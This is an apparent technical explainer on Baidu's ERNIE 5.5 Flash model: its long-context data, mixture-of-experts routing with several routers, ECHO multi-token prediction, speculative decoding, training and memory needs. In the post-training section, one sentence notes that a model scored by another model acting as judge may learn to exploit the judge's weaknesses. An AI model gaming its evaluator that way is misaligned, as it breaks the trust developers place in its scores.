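Baidu also prepared the model for long texts with three sources of training data, according to 智东西. It filtered natural documents for passages that depend on much earlier ones. It joined real texts with distracting passages on similar subjects, so that the model couldn't find the right passage by topic alone. It also generated exercises, including questions that require several steps or a citation, and retrieval tasks modelled on MRCR. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to, for example, the third one. This practice probably helps with real documents too, but it makes a high MRCR score less informative because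 the model has trained for that type of question.

The main published evidence for the Preview comes from AA-LCR, a test of long-context reasoning from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's questions require the model to combine information from several real documents, such as company reports. Local Model Watch reproduces the scores for version 1.1 from Baidu's model card.

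| Model | Developer | AA-LCR v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 82.7 / 80.7* |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 80.0* |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 79.7 / 78.0* |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Baidu | 79.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 77.3* |

The asterisks probably mark scores from Baidu's own runs of rival models, preceded by the developer's published score where there is one. Baidu measured its own model's score.

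The five models' scores are practically level. The original version of AA-LCR has 100 questions, and every score in the table ends in .0, .3 or .7, as an average of three runs over 100 questions would. The choice of questions alone gives a score near 80 a standard error of about 4 points. ERNIE's design therefore seems to put it at little or no disadvantage at this length against models that use other forms of attention, which is a good result given that only six of its layers have exact access to distant tokens.

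Inputs in the original AA-LCR average about 100,000 tokens, and those in version 1.1 are probably similar in length. That is roughly a tenth of the Preview's window and shorter than the longest texts in pre-training, so the test can't show whether the model still works well on much longer inputs.

*baidu Models*, a page in the model directory LLMBase, lists the older ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview from November 2025 at 6.7% on a version of the same test, using Artificial Analysis's figures. Baidu has very likely made progress since then, but the difference between 6.7 and 79.0 is a poor measure of how much. Artificial Analysis measured the old score and Baidu the new one, and the test version may have changed. A score as low as 6.7% from a model that did well on other tests also suggests a technical problem, such as many of the inputs not fitting into its context window.

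There is no known result for either ERNIE 5.5 Flash model near a million tokens. 智东西 writes that the Base model did well on six long-context benchmarks, but it doesn't name them or give their input lengths. Some could include inputs longer than 128K tokens.

Until someone publishes such a test, people who need more than 128K tokens should run their own. They can place details from their own documents at different depths in texts of 128K, 256K, 512K and a million tokens, ask about them, and see where the answers get worse. Some questions should require combining details from several places, since models are often much better at finding one detail than at connecting several.

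## How the model uses 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters at a time

In each layer of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and then a feed-forward network processes that vector by itself. In the first layer this network is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of it. In each of the other 42 layers, a token instead passes through ten of 512 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Local Model Watch gives these numbers from the Preview's model card, and they match Baidu's description of the Base.

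A token therefore passes through 420 of the model's 21,504 selectable experts on its way to the last layer. Training determines what each expert does, and its role often doesn't match any subject a person would name, such as law or chemistry.

### Inside an expert layer

A token leaves attention as a vector of 4,096 numbers, here called h. The expert layer multiplies h by a learned matrix that shortens it to 2,048 numbers. The experts work on this shorter vector, called the latent, which gives Baidu's "Latent MoE" design its name.

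For each expert, each router multiplies the numbers in the full vector h by 4,096 learned numbers and adds up the products. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each sum into a score between 0 and 1. ERNIE has several routers in each layer and adds up their scores for each expert. It applies a small correction to these totals, and the ten experts with the highest results process the token.

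Each of the ten selected experts takes in the same 2,048 numbers and returns 2,048 new ones. The layer combines the ten outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. According to 智东西, the layer also multiplies each expert's weight by a number learned for that expert. It then rescales the combined vector to keep its size steady from layer to layer, and uses a single matrix to expand it back to 4,096 numbers. The layer then adds the output of the shared expert, which is always used.

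The small correction spreads tokens evenly across the experts. Without it, a few experts could get most of the tokens. The chips holding them would become a bottleneck, and the other experts would learn very little. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty could make the model's predictions less accurate. Baidu instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the training software raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many. The layer adds the bias to each expert's score when it picks the ten experts, but uses the score without the bias to weight their outputs. An underused expert can therefore get more tokens without its output getting extra weight.

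Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent MoE*, the Baidu paper behind this part of the model, give the formulas. With sᵢ as the total score of expert i, bᵢ as its bias and αᵢ as its learned multiplier:

- selection: the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ
- weight of a selected expert: gᵢ = αᵢ × sᵢ / (sum of the selected experts' scores)

Shortening the vector reduces both the arithmetic and the amount of data sent between chips. The experts are usually spread over several chips, so the system must send a copy of the vector to each chosen expert and collect the result. Ten copies of the latent contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 40,960 for ten copies of the full vector. 智东西 reports that the experts' arithmetic also falls by about half. The two projections add some arithmetic back, so the net reduction is about 43%.

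ERNIE uses a more stable version of the latent design, according to 智东西. Zhao and colleagues credit the original design to Elango and colleagues, who published it earlier in 2026, and the more stable version to the team behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### Checking the parameter count

Baidu's published dimensions are detailed enough to check the headline figure of 280 billion. Each expert takes in 2,048 numbers, has an inner width of 2,048 and returns 2,048. Baidu uses a type of expert known as a gated linear unit, which normally has three matrices: two that process the input side by side and one that produces the output. If that holds here, the count is:

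- one expert: 3 × 2,048 × 2,048 = 12.6 million parameters
- one layer: 512 experts, or 6.44 billion
- 42 layers: 270.6 billion

The selectable experts therefore hold about 97% of the model, and everything else shares the remaining 9.4 billion parameters.

The active parameters take more guesswork. The table shows a reconstruction from the published dimensions, with the assumptions behind each figure.

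| Part | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experts in each of 42 layers | 5.3 billion | Published sizes, assuming three matrices per expert |
| Shared experts | 1.1 billion | Assumes they work on the full vector, with an inner width of 2,048 |
| Projections to and from the latent | 0.7 billion | Published sizes |
| Routers | 0.2 billion | Assumes two per layer |
| Output head | 0.8 billion | About 200,000 possible tokens × 4,096 |
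| Attention, the dense first layer and other parts | About 6 billion | What remains of Baidu's 14 billion |

The last row is only a remainder, but we can check it against the published count of 14 billion active parameters. Adding the ten experts' 5.3 billion to the 9.4 billion outside the selectable experts gives 14.7 billion. That includes a table of about 0.8 billion parameters that converts each incoming token to a vector. Developers often leave this table out of the active count because the model looks up only one row per token, and without it the sum is 13.9 billion. Such close agreement is partly luck, because Baidu rounds the 280 billion total to the nearest billion at best, but the two published figures are clearly compatible.

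The experts account for nearly all of the stored parameters but well under half of the active ones. Using five experts instead of ten would reduce the active count by only 2.6 billion.

Hugging Face counts about 6 billion more parameters in the Base than Baidu does, which is close to the size of one expert layer by the same arithmetic. The files may contain a second copy of the last layer, which the model reuses when it drafts several tokens at once, though no source confirms this.

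### What can go wrong with one router

Most mixture-of-experts models have a single router in each layer. Baidu found that the router's scores poorly predict which experts would help with a token, especially from the middle of the network onwards.

A router's mistakes are also hard to correct in training. The best expert for a token may rank eleventh, just below the ten that run. Training adjusts those ten and their scores to improve the prediction. Because the eleventh expert didn't run, the result doesn't show that it would have done better. The ten get more training on similar tokens, and the router becomes more likely to choose them again.

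Zhao and colleagues measured the problem in a research model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The model had 24 layers with 256 experts each, and each token used eight experts per layer. They ran all 256 experts on a sample of tokens and ranked them by the size of their outputs, divided by each expert's average output size. The average correlation between this ranking and the router's was 0.12, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

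The size of an expert's output is only a rough measure of its usefulness. A large output can make the prediction worse, particularly for a kind of token the expert rarely processed in training. The low correlation could mean that the router chooses experts badly, that output size is a poor measure, or both. A more direct test would force the model to use different experts and record how its prediction error changes.

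### Adding up several routers' scores

Baidu's remedy, Multi-Router, gives each layer several routers that start from different random numbers and score the same experts. The layer adds up their scores before selecting experts. In the following invented example, a layer has two routers and selects two of three experts.

| Expert | Router 1 | Router 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
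| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Router 1 alone would have selected A and B. With both routers, the layer selects B and C. Both routers score B fairly highly, while C is selected almost entirely because of its score from Router 2. Ignoring the learned multipliers, B's output gets 57% of the weight and C's gets 43%.

If C had been getting too many tokens, its bias might have fallen to −0.20. Its selection total would then be 0.75, and A would take its place. A's weight would still come from its score of 0.80, so A would get 39% of the weight and B 61%.

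The formulas imply that under Multi-Router, every router learns from every expert the layer selects, including those it scored poorly. In the example, Router 1 gave C only 0.05, but training will raise that score if C helps. A single router would have left C idle and learned nothing about it. Multi-Router still gives no learning signal to experts the layer doesn't select.

The layer has to apply the sigmoid to each router's scores before adding them. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and adding two such sums gives another weighted sum, which a single router could compute. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, a single router of this kind generally can't reproduce the sum of two sigmoid outputs.

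At ERNIE's dimensions, each extra router adds 2.1 million parameters per layer, or 88 million in all, about 0.03% of the model. It doesn't change the number of experts that run. Baidu says only that ERNIE has "several" routers. Zhao and colleagues used two by default.

### Multi-Router and Multi-View

Zhao and colleagues' paper also describes a larger method, Multi-View, which includes Multi-Router but changes what the experts receive. Each router has its own matrix for shortening h, so two routers produce two different latents, or views. Each expert receives a blend of the two views, weighted by the routers' scores for it. In the example, B's blend would be 48% the first view and 52% the second, while C's would be 5% and 95%. With Multi-Router alone, B and C receive the same latent.

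ERNIE 5.5 Flash appears to use only Multi-Router. Baidu calls the layer "Multi-Router Latent MoE", and both Baidu and 智东西 describe one projection into the latent space, with no blending of views. The paper's headline gain of 1.18 points is for Multi-View, so about half of it is relevant to ERNIE.

Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of the research model on 708 billion tokens each and gave them nine tests.

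| | Single router | Multi-Router | Multi-View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (four tests) | 49.38 | 49.47 | 50.48 |
| Factual knowledge (three tests) | 11.33 | 11.71 | 11.66 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 30.00 | 32.86 | 35.60 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 36.10 | 37.31 | 35.76 |
| Mean of all nine tests | 33.07 | 33.69 | 34.25 |
| Training loss at the end | 2.25621 | 2.25047 | 2.24883 |

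The test scores are weak evidence for Multi-Router. Half of its 0.62-point average gain comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25. Even the largest version of GPQA has fewer than 600 questions, so chance can easily move a score by 2 or 3 points. Across the other eight tests, Multi-Router gained 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.63 for Multi-View.

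The training loss is more convincing because it averages over a huge number of predictions. Multi-Router reduced it by 0.0057, while two nearly identical runs differed by at most 0.0012. The improvement is probably real, but it is only a quarter of one percent of the loss. Multi-View reduced the loss by a further 0.0016, which is barely more than the difference between those two runs.

The trained Multi-View model did at least rely on the proportions in which it blended its experts' outputs. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled those proportions among each token's eight selected experts in the last layer, the prediction error rose by 0.0134, more than the method had lowered the training loss.

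They also tried other versions of Multi-Router in shorter runs. A third router reduced the loss by another 0.0006, too little to distinguish from chance. Taking the higher of the two scores, or multiplying them, worked almost as well as adding them. Having a second router seems to matter more than how the layer combines the scores.

Baidu's explanation of why Multi-Router helps is less certain. The correlation between the routers' scores and the experts' measured usefulness rose from 0.1245 to 0.1346. Zhao and colleagues present this as a relative gain of 8.1%, and report a gain of about 58% in the layer where a single router did worst, from 0.06 to 0.10. The correlation improved in 17 of the 24 layers but remained weak. Multi-Router may work mainly because combining two imperfect scores evens out some of their errors.

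All three versions used the same random seed, and the paper tests only one model size. ERNIE has 28 times as many parameters as the tested model, and Baidu trained it on 47 times as many tokens. The gain could be larger or smaller at that scale.

### Evidence from outside Baidu

In November 2026, Veselý and Jitaru independently tested the idea of combining routers on much smaller networks, in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* They tried up to 32 routers on two image-recognition tasks and two prediction tasks with tabular data. More routers reduced the error on three of the four tasks, by about 10% at best, with little further improvement beyond 16 routers. On the fourth, recognising digits in photographs, one router was much better than none, but adding more brought no consistent gain.

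On three tasks, averaging the routers' weights worked better than a form of multiplication. Training the routers to disagree with each other made no consistent difference, which fits Baidu's decision to rely on different random starting points. Veselý and Jitaru concluded that the gains were modest and probably not worth the extra computation, although they didn't measure running time.

The study's conclusion about the overhead of extra routers doesn't carry over to ERNIE, because the study's routers were small multi-layer networks similar in size to the experts, whereas an extra router in ERNIE is a single matrix that is tiny next to the experts. The study's models also used every expert on every input and varied only the weight given to each, so the study couldn't test whether extra routers help a model recover from leaving out the right expert, which is Baidu's main argument for them.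 It does support the simpler claim that combining several routers tends to help a little.

### Residual streams, output head and tokenizer

Baidu names three other changes to the architecture: mHC, MultiMax and the R2L tokenizer.

mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) concerns the path between the parts of the model. In an ordinary model, each attention or feed-forward step adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is known as the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues describe mHC as a variant of hyper-connections, a design with several residual streams and learned mixing between them. The expert layer needs no changes to work with mHC, since it still takes in one vector and returns one.

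MultiMax changes the last step, in which the model turns its scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities. Developers can sharpen those probabilities by lowering a setting called the temperature, which makes absurd continuations less likely but also suppresses reasonable alternatives to the top choice. MultiMax learns different temperatures for different ranges of scores, so it can make the many bad candidates less likely while keeping several good ones probable. 智东西 reports that MultiMax clearly lowered ERNIE's pre-training loss with almost no overhead, but gives no figure.

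The original paper, *MultiMax* (2024), reports a small gain in a model with 156 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 29.4 to 29.0 when MultiMax was used in the attention layers, and to 28.7 when it was also used at the output.

The R2L ("right to left") tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the right. It divides 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, as commas would. Starting from the left would give 123, 456 and 7. If the model has to add 89123 to that number, the R2L tokenizer splits 89123 into 89 and 123, so the last token of each number covers the hundreds, tens and units. A left-to-right tokenizer would split it into 891 and 23, and the model would have to line up 7 with 23 before adding.

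## How the model was trained, and how it drafts several tokens at once

Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, about 120 for each of its parameters. During pre-training, the model learned to predict both the next token and the one after it. Baidu says this improved the model's reasoning and coding. It also lets the finished model write faster by drafting several tokens and then checking them together.

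### The training text

According to 智东西, Baidu put most of its effort into text from web pages, code and long documents. It collected web pages in many languages, extracted the text and used other models to filter out poor pages. 智东西 doesn't give the share of each kind of text.

Most code on the internet is in finished files, which don't show how programmers arrived at them. Baidu therefore added bug reports, individual changes, proposals to merge a change into a project, and reviewers' comments to the training data. It also added series of changes to the same project, automatically generated tests, and fixes that had passed a project's automatic checks.

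When a training text contains a bug report followed by the fix, the model can predict the fix much better if it uses the report and the relevant code, which may be in a different file. This task is closer to what a coding agent does than completing a single file. The need to use code from other files is also one reason for training on long texts, since a whole project takes up a lot of the context window.

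Baidu believes such abilities are hard to add later. That is plausible because post-training usually uses far less text than pre-training, but 智东西 reports no experiment that tests this view.

### Muon and FP8 arithmetic

Baidu trained the model with Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024. After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how the prediction error would change if each weight were slightly larger. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for years, scales the adjustment for each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once.

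The average gradient for a weight matrix over recent steps tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. This average, M, can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon sets all these strengths to roughly 1, so the update is approximately UVᵀ and the weaker directions affect the weights about as much as the stronger ones.

Muon needs the complete matrix to do this, but a large training system spreads its data over many chips. 凤凰网 reports that Baidu improved the distributed version of Muon to reduce memory use and communication between chips. FlashMask-4, Baidu's routine for computing attention, had a similar purpose. Baidu designed it for wide heads, such as the 512-number heads in the model's HCA layers.

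Baidu also saved resources by training in FP8 mixed precision, since many recent chips can multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as BF16 ones. But FP8 rounds coarsely, because the format developers most often use for weights has only eight values from 1 up to, but not including, 2. "Mixed precision" means the software uses wider formats where rounding would do the most damage, typically for long sums and the master copy of the weights.

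By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For ERNIE 5.5 Flash that comes to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting attention. News reports don't mention which chips Baidu used, how long the training took or what it cost.

### From the Base to the Preview

雷峰网 lists four areas in which Baidu trained the Preview further.

| Area | Training material |
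|---|---|
| Coding | More than 14 million executable tasks, and records of agents working in several software frameworks |
| 3D modelling | Dedicated training with Blender and CAD programs |
| Knowledge work | 300,000 workspaces and 10 million files from finance, law and other fields |
| Content creation | More than 150,000 practice environments and over a thousand "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs), with about 5,300 minutes of finished video |

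Local Model Watch, citing the model card, reports that the coding work ranges from repairing existing programs to building complete new applications, and includes work with the game engines Unreal, Unity and Godot. It adds that in 3D modelling, the model has to work out shapes and their positions from a written description.

An executable task is one whose result software can check. For example, the model writes a program, and the training software runs it to see whether it works. Developers usually combine such tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. A legal memo or a 3D temple is harder to score, so developers often use another model as the judge, but the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

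One of Baidu's demonstrations suggests a way to make visual work more like executable tasks. The model spent 11 hours building a martial-arts game in Unreal Engine. When play-testing revealed characters floating above the ground and a misplaced camera, the model turned each fault into a measurable test and kept changing the code. But this is a single example that Baidu chose to publish.

The launch coverage leaves out most of what another developer would need to repeat the post-training:

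- how much of it was imitation of good examples and how much was reinforcement learning
- how Baidu scored work that has no automatic check
- which models produced the records of agents at work
- how much computing power it took

It also doesn't mention mid-training, a stage in which developers typically continue pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Baidu says the Base comes before both mid-training and post-training, so the Preview may have gone through both.

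More post-training may still be to come, since 智东西 wrote on 5 November that an official version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash would follow soon.

### Predicting more than one token ahead

Ordinary pre-training scores only the model's prediction of the next token, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Multi-token prediction (MTP) also scores predictions of later tokens. This is meant to make the model's internal vectors contain information about text beyond the next token.

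Early versions predicted the later tokens independently of each other. If a sentence could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might predict "New" and then "Angeles". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, avoided this with an extra module attached to the end of the main network. The module uses the network's final vector and the next token to predict the token after that.

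*ECHO* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026), Baidu's paper on the method it used for ERNIE, argues that such modules train the main network only indirectly. When a module predicts wrongly, the software adjusts the module and, through the vector the module received, the main network. But the module's own full layer of weights can absorb much of the correction, while the main network continues to specialise in predicting the next token.

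Modules also make the model larger, because each additional drafted token needs its own. In ERNIE, the experts of a single layer hold 6.4 billion parameters, so a module with the same type of layer would enlarge the model by more than 2%. Developers therefore usually stop at one module. The Chinese company Xiaomi found that adding more to its MiMo model brought no further improvement.

### ECHO uses the last layer again

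ECHO (Efficient Causal Self-Recursion) has no separate prediction module. The model's own last layer predicts the later tokens too:

hₜ = T(F(hₜ₋₁, e(xₜ)))

Here, hₜ₋₁ is the vector the last layer just produced, and e(xₜ) is the vector for the next token. F is a small "fusion" layer that merges the two, and T is the model's last layer. The method adds no weights other than F's.

Given "The capital of France is", ERNIE runs all 43 layers once and predicts "Paris" (xₜ). The fusion layer then merges the last layer's output with the vector for "Paris", and the last layer runs again to predict the next token, perhaps a full stop. Repeating this step drafts more tokens without running the first 42 layers. The model uses its own prediction as xₜ when drafting an answer, whereas in training xₜ is the real next token from the text.

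An error in a later prediction now directly changes weights that the model also uses to predict the next token. This could help if both tasks need similar information, or hurt if they require conflicting changes to the weights. Zhou and colleagues reduce the influence of the later predictions by multiplying the error from those predictions by 0.3 before adding it to the ordinary error.

They also found a way to train on distant tokens more cheaply. The "depth" is the number of extra tokens the model predicts. At each training step, the software draws a depth of 1, 2 or 3 at random, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and trains every depth up to that number. The average is:

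0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5

The model trains on the first extra token at every step, on the second at 40% of steps and on the third at 10%. This averages 1.5 extra tokens per step, half the extra work of always training on all three. Predictions further ahead are less reliable, so training on them less often also limits the noise they add to the last layer's training.

智东西 reports that Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash with "single-step" ECHO, which always predicts one extra token. Baidu apparently didn't use the random depths that were used to train the much smaller models in the paper.

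### Drafting and checking

A language model normally needs a full pass through its layers for each new token. When it serves only a few users, the chips spend much of each pass waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so they have spare arithmetic capacity to process several tokens together.

Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity, as vLLM (2026) explains in *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*. A lightweight drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps the tokens before the first rejected one and discards the rest. The pass also yields one token from the full model, which replaces the rejected token or, if the whole draft was accepted, follows it.

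The check can preserve the full model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the full model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "rug" 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The engine always accepts a drafted "rug", but accepts a drafted "mat" three times out of four (0.6 / 0.8) and otherwise replaces it with "rug". "Mat" then appears with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as it would without drafting. In this example, the engine accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

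If aᵢ is the probability of accepting the draft's token i once the engine has accepted all the earlier ones, and K is the length of the draft, the average number of tokens from one pass is:

E[τ] = 1 + Σ (from d = 1 to K) of a₁ × a₂ × … × a_d

With three drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8 at each position, the model produces on average 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95, tokens per step. The 1 is the full model's own token. The table shows how this average depends on the acceptance rate and draft length.

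| Acceptance rate | 1 drafted token | 3 drafted tokens | 7 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 4.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.44 | 5.70 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.5, a long draft is almost useless. The first positions also matter most, because a rejection there discards everything that follows. Acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 3.12 tokens per pass, while the same rates in reverse order give 2.76. This is another reason to train the nearest tokens most often.

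The increase in speed is smaller than these averages because drafting and checking take time. Checking is relatively slow in a mixture-of-experts model like ERNIE, since each token may need different experts. By the earlier estimate, ten experts in every layer account for 5.3 billion of ERNIE's 14 billion active parameters. A pass over the current token and three drafted ones could therefore read up to 30 billion parameters from memory. Each drafted token adds about 1.1 billion more for the last layer and the output head.

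In that worst case, the chips read about 33 billion parameters to produce 2.95 tokens, or 11 billion per token instead of 14 billion. The saving is larger if neighbouring tokens share experts, or if the experts are stored in a more compact number format than the other weights. When many people use the model at once, the chips read most of the experts anyway, but they have less spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

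### Tests of ECHO on small models

Zhou and colleagues tested ECHO on models with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Each model had 24 layers, all with MLA attention, and trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens. One run took about three days on 192 Nvidia H800 chips. ERNIE 5.5 Flash needed nearly 800 times as much computation as one of these runs, by the six-operations rule, which explains why Baidu tests new methods on small models first.

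The baseline was DeepSeek's method with either one or three attached modules. The table gives average scores on fourteen tests.

| | DeepSeek, depth 1 | ECHO, depth 1 | DeepSeek, depth 3 | ECHO, depth 3 | ECHO, random depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (2 tests) | 48.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning (4) | 48.0 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Code (3) | 25.6 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 28.0 |
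| Multiple choice (2) | 41.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Questions answered from memory (3) | 15.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| All 14 tests | 35.22 | 35.73 | 35.38 | 36.36 | 36.34 |

Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 raised ECHO's average by 0.63 points, but raised the average for DeepSeek's method by only 0.16. At depth 3, ECHO led by 2.63 points on reasoning and 2.23 on code. Training with random depths worked as well as always training with three, and took half the extra computation.

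However, ECHO gained more from depth overall only because of one test. On the reasoning test BBH, DeepSeek's method fell from 46.91 at depth 1 to 40.18 at depth 3, while ECHO rose from 46.44 to 50.02. On the other thirteen tests, the extra depth improved DeepSeek's method by 0.70 points on average and ECHO by 0.39. The attached modules may have harmed this kind of reasoning, or something may have gone wrong in that run, for instance with the format of the answers. Zhou and colleagues trained the depth-3 models only once, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

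The depth-1 results are more relevant to ERNIE and more reliable. ECHO led by 0.52 points in the first pair of runs and by 0.78 when Zhou and colleagues trained both models again. When they continued training the first pair to twice as many tokens, the lead was 0.50. On the nine tests of mathematics, reasoning and code, ECHO led by 0.88 in the first pair and 0.99 in the second.

On the five tests of multiple choice and factual questions, ECHO was 0.14 points behind in the first pair and 0.40 ahead in the second, so the difference is within the variation between runs. Its lead in code is more consistent but still small. On HumanEval+, ECHO solved five more of the 164 programming problems than DeepSeek's method did in each of the three comparisons.

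ECHO's error on the next token (depth 1) was about 0.004 higher than with DeepSeek's method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that predicting later tokens pushes the model towards more lasting features of the text, which help on tests without improving the next prediction. This may be true, but without a lower next-token error, the case for ECHO depends on test scores, which are noisier.

The lead grew after supervised fine-tuning, in which the models trained on example conversations. ECHO with random depths of up to three led DeepSeek's method by 1.61 points, and a version with depths of up to seven led by 2.10. Before fine-tuning, the second version had scored lower than the first. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once and do not explain the reversal.

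The experiments also didn't include a model trained only to predict the next token, so the results show that ECHO does slightly better than an attached module, but not how much either method improves on ordinary training. Baidu told 智东西 that single-step ECHO clearly helped ERNIE 5.5 Flash with reasoning and code, but 智东西 gives no scores comparing the model with and without it.

### Drafts from the small models

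The last layer can keep drafting beyond the depth it was trained for, because each further token uses the same weights. In the small models trained to depth 3, the average number of tokens per pass rose at a nearly constant rate as drafts lengthened to seven tokens. With DeepSeek's three modules, each further token added less to the average. This comparison pooled two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, where the next few tokens are often fairly predictable.

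Zhou and colleagues also compared ECHO with EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark, three drafters that developers add after training. On open-ended work, such as conversation, summaries and repairs to real software, the full model accepted longer drafts from ECHO than from the other three. DFlash and DSpark draft a whole block in parallel, which works better on simple mathematics and code, where the next tokens are easier to predict. On less predictable text, the full model rejects much of the block.

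ECHO may have done better because it learned from all 600 billion tokens along with the rest of the model, while the added drafters were trained for about one to two days on 24 chips. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to DSpark because Zhou and colleagues switched off its scheduler, which decides how much of each draft to check. They did so because the scheduler needs separate calibration for the hardware and the type of text.

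ERNIE 5.5 Flash was pre-trained to predict only one extra token, so it has to draft further beyond its training than these models do. 智东西 reports that it can still draft several tokens in a row, and that the full model accepts more of them than it would from an attached module trained the same way. The report gives no acceptance rate.

### The speed of ERNIE 5.5 Flash itself

The only published speed in tokens per second is more than 200 for each user of Baidu's API. 雷峰网 reports it without saying who measured it, on what hardware or with how long an input. At 2.95 tokens per pass, generating 200 tokens a second would take about 68 passes a second, compared with 200 without drafting. But nobody has published ERNIE's actual average number of tokens per pass, so the share of the speed that comes from ECHO is unknown. Powerful chips and compact number formats may also account for much of it.

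紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) and 东方财富网 both describe the model's decoding speed as "extreme" but give no figure. In 雷峰网's own test, the model took 7 minutes and 32 seconds to generate a small rhythm game over several rounds. 雷峰网 doesn't give the number of tokens, so the time can't be converted into a speed.

An automated research system, ERNIE Evolve, was also used to speed up the model on Baidu's Kunlun P800 chips. After about 168 hours of testing changes, the system raised generation speed to 623.6% of its starting level in a setting designed for fast responses. In a separate setting, where the same input must always give the same output, throughput rose to 133.7% of its starting level and the average time per token fell by 26%. 雷峰网 does not report the starting speeds, and a sixfold improvement would be much easier to achieve from a slow start.

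## Running the model on one's own hardware

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview needs about 200 GB of fast memory in its smallest format and nearly 700 GB in its largest. A good gaming PC has 16 to 32 GB on its graphics card, so people run models of this size on servers with several accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic and have their own fast memory.

### Memory for the weights

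The simplest estimate of the memory the model needs is 280 billion parameters multiplied by the number of bytes per parameter. The table compares this estimate with the memory budgets that vLLM lists for the model.

| Format | Bytes per weight | Simple estimate | vLLM's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 560 GB | 688 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 280 GB | 347 GB |
| FP4 | 0.5 | 140 GB | 200 GB |

The memory budgets were probably calculated rather than measured, because vLLM gives recipe writers a formula for memory. They appear to be the size of the weights plus 20% for everything else. Without the added 20%, the BF16 budget is 573 GB, which is what 286 billion parameters would need, and Hugging Face lists that many for the Base model.

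For FP4, the same calculation leaves 167 GB, well above 140 GB. The format is MXFP4, in which each block of 32 weights shares an extra byte that sets their scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits. Developers also tend to convert only the experts to 4 bits and keep attention and other sensitive parts in a wider format. If Baidu did this and left the rest in BF16, the total would be about 166 GB.

All of these weights have to be in memory because the next token may use different experts. If the router chose experts uniformly at random, 100 tokens would use 86% of the experts in a layer, and 235 tokens would use 99%. Routing is less random on real text, but a paragraph or two will still use most of the model.

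Keeping the experts on disk and fetching them when needed would be very slow. The 420 experts that process one token take up about 2.8 GB in FP4. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 7 GB a second, so the model would produce at most two or three tokens a second unless many of the experts were already in memory.

### Memory for each user

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights, and each user needs a separate cache. The cache is small for a model of this kind because most layers store one entry per 128 tokens. Baidu's published configuration gives the number of layers and the compression ratio, but calculating the cache's size in gigabytes also requires the width of each entry.

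The estimate below uses DeepSeek-V3.2's sizes for an MLA entry (576 numbers) and for the key that the indexer stores (132 bytes). DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the same kind of attention in its full-context layers. The estimate also assumes that an HCA entry is a single vector of 512 numbers, and that MLA and HCA entries are in BF16.

| | Bytes per token | 128K tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six MLA layers | 6,912 | 0.91 GB | 7.25 GB |
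| Their indexers | 792 | 0.10 GB | 0.83 GB |
| 37 HCA layers | 296 | 0.04 GB | 0.31 GB |
| Total | 8,000 | 1.05 GB | 8.39 GB |

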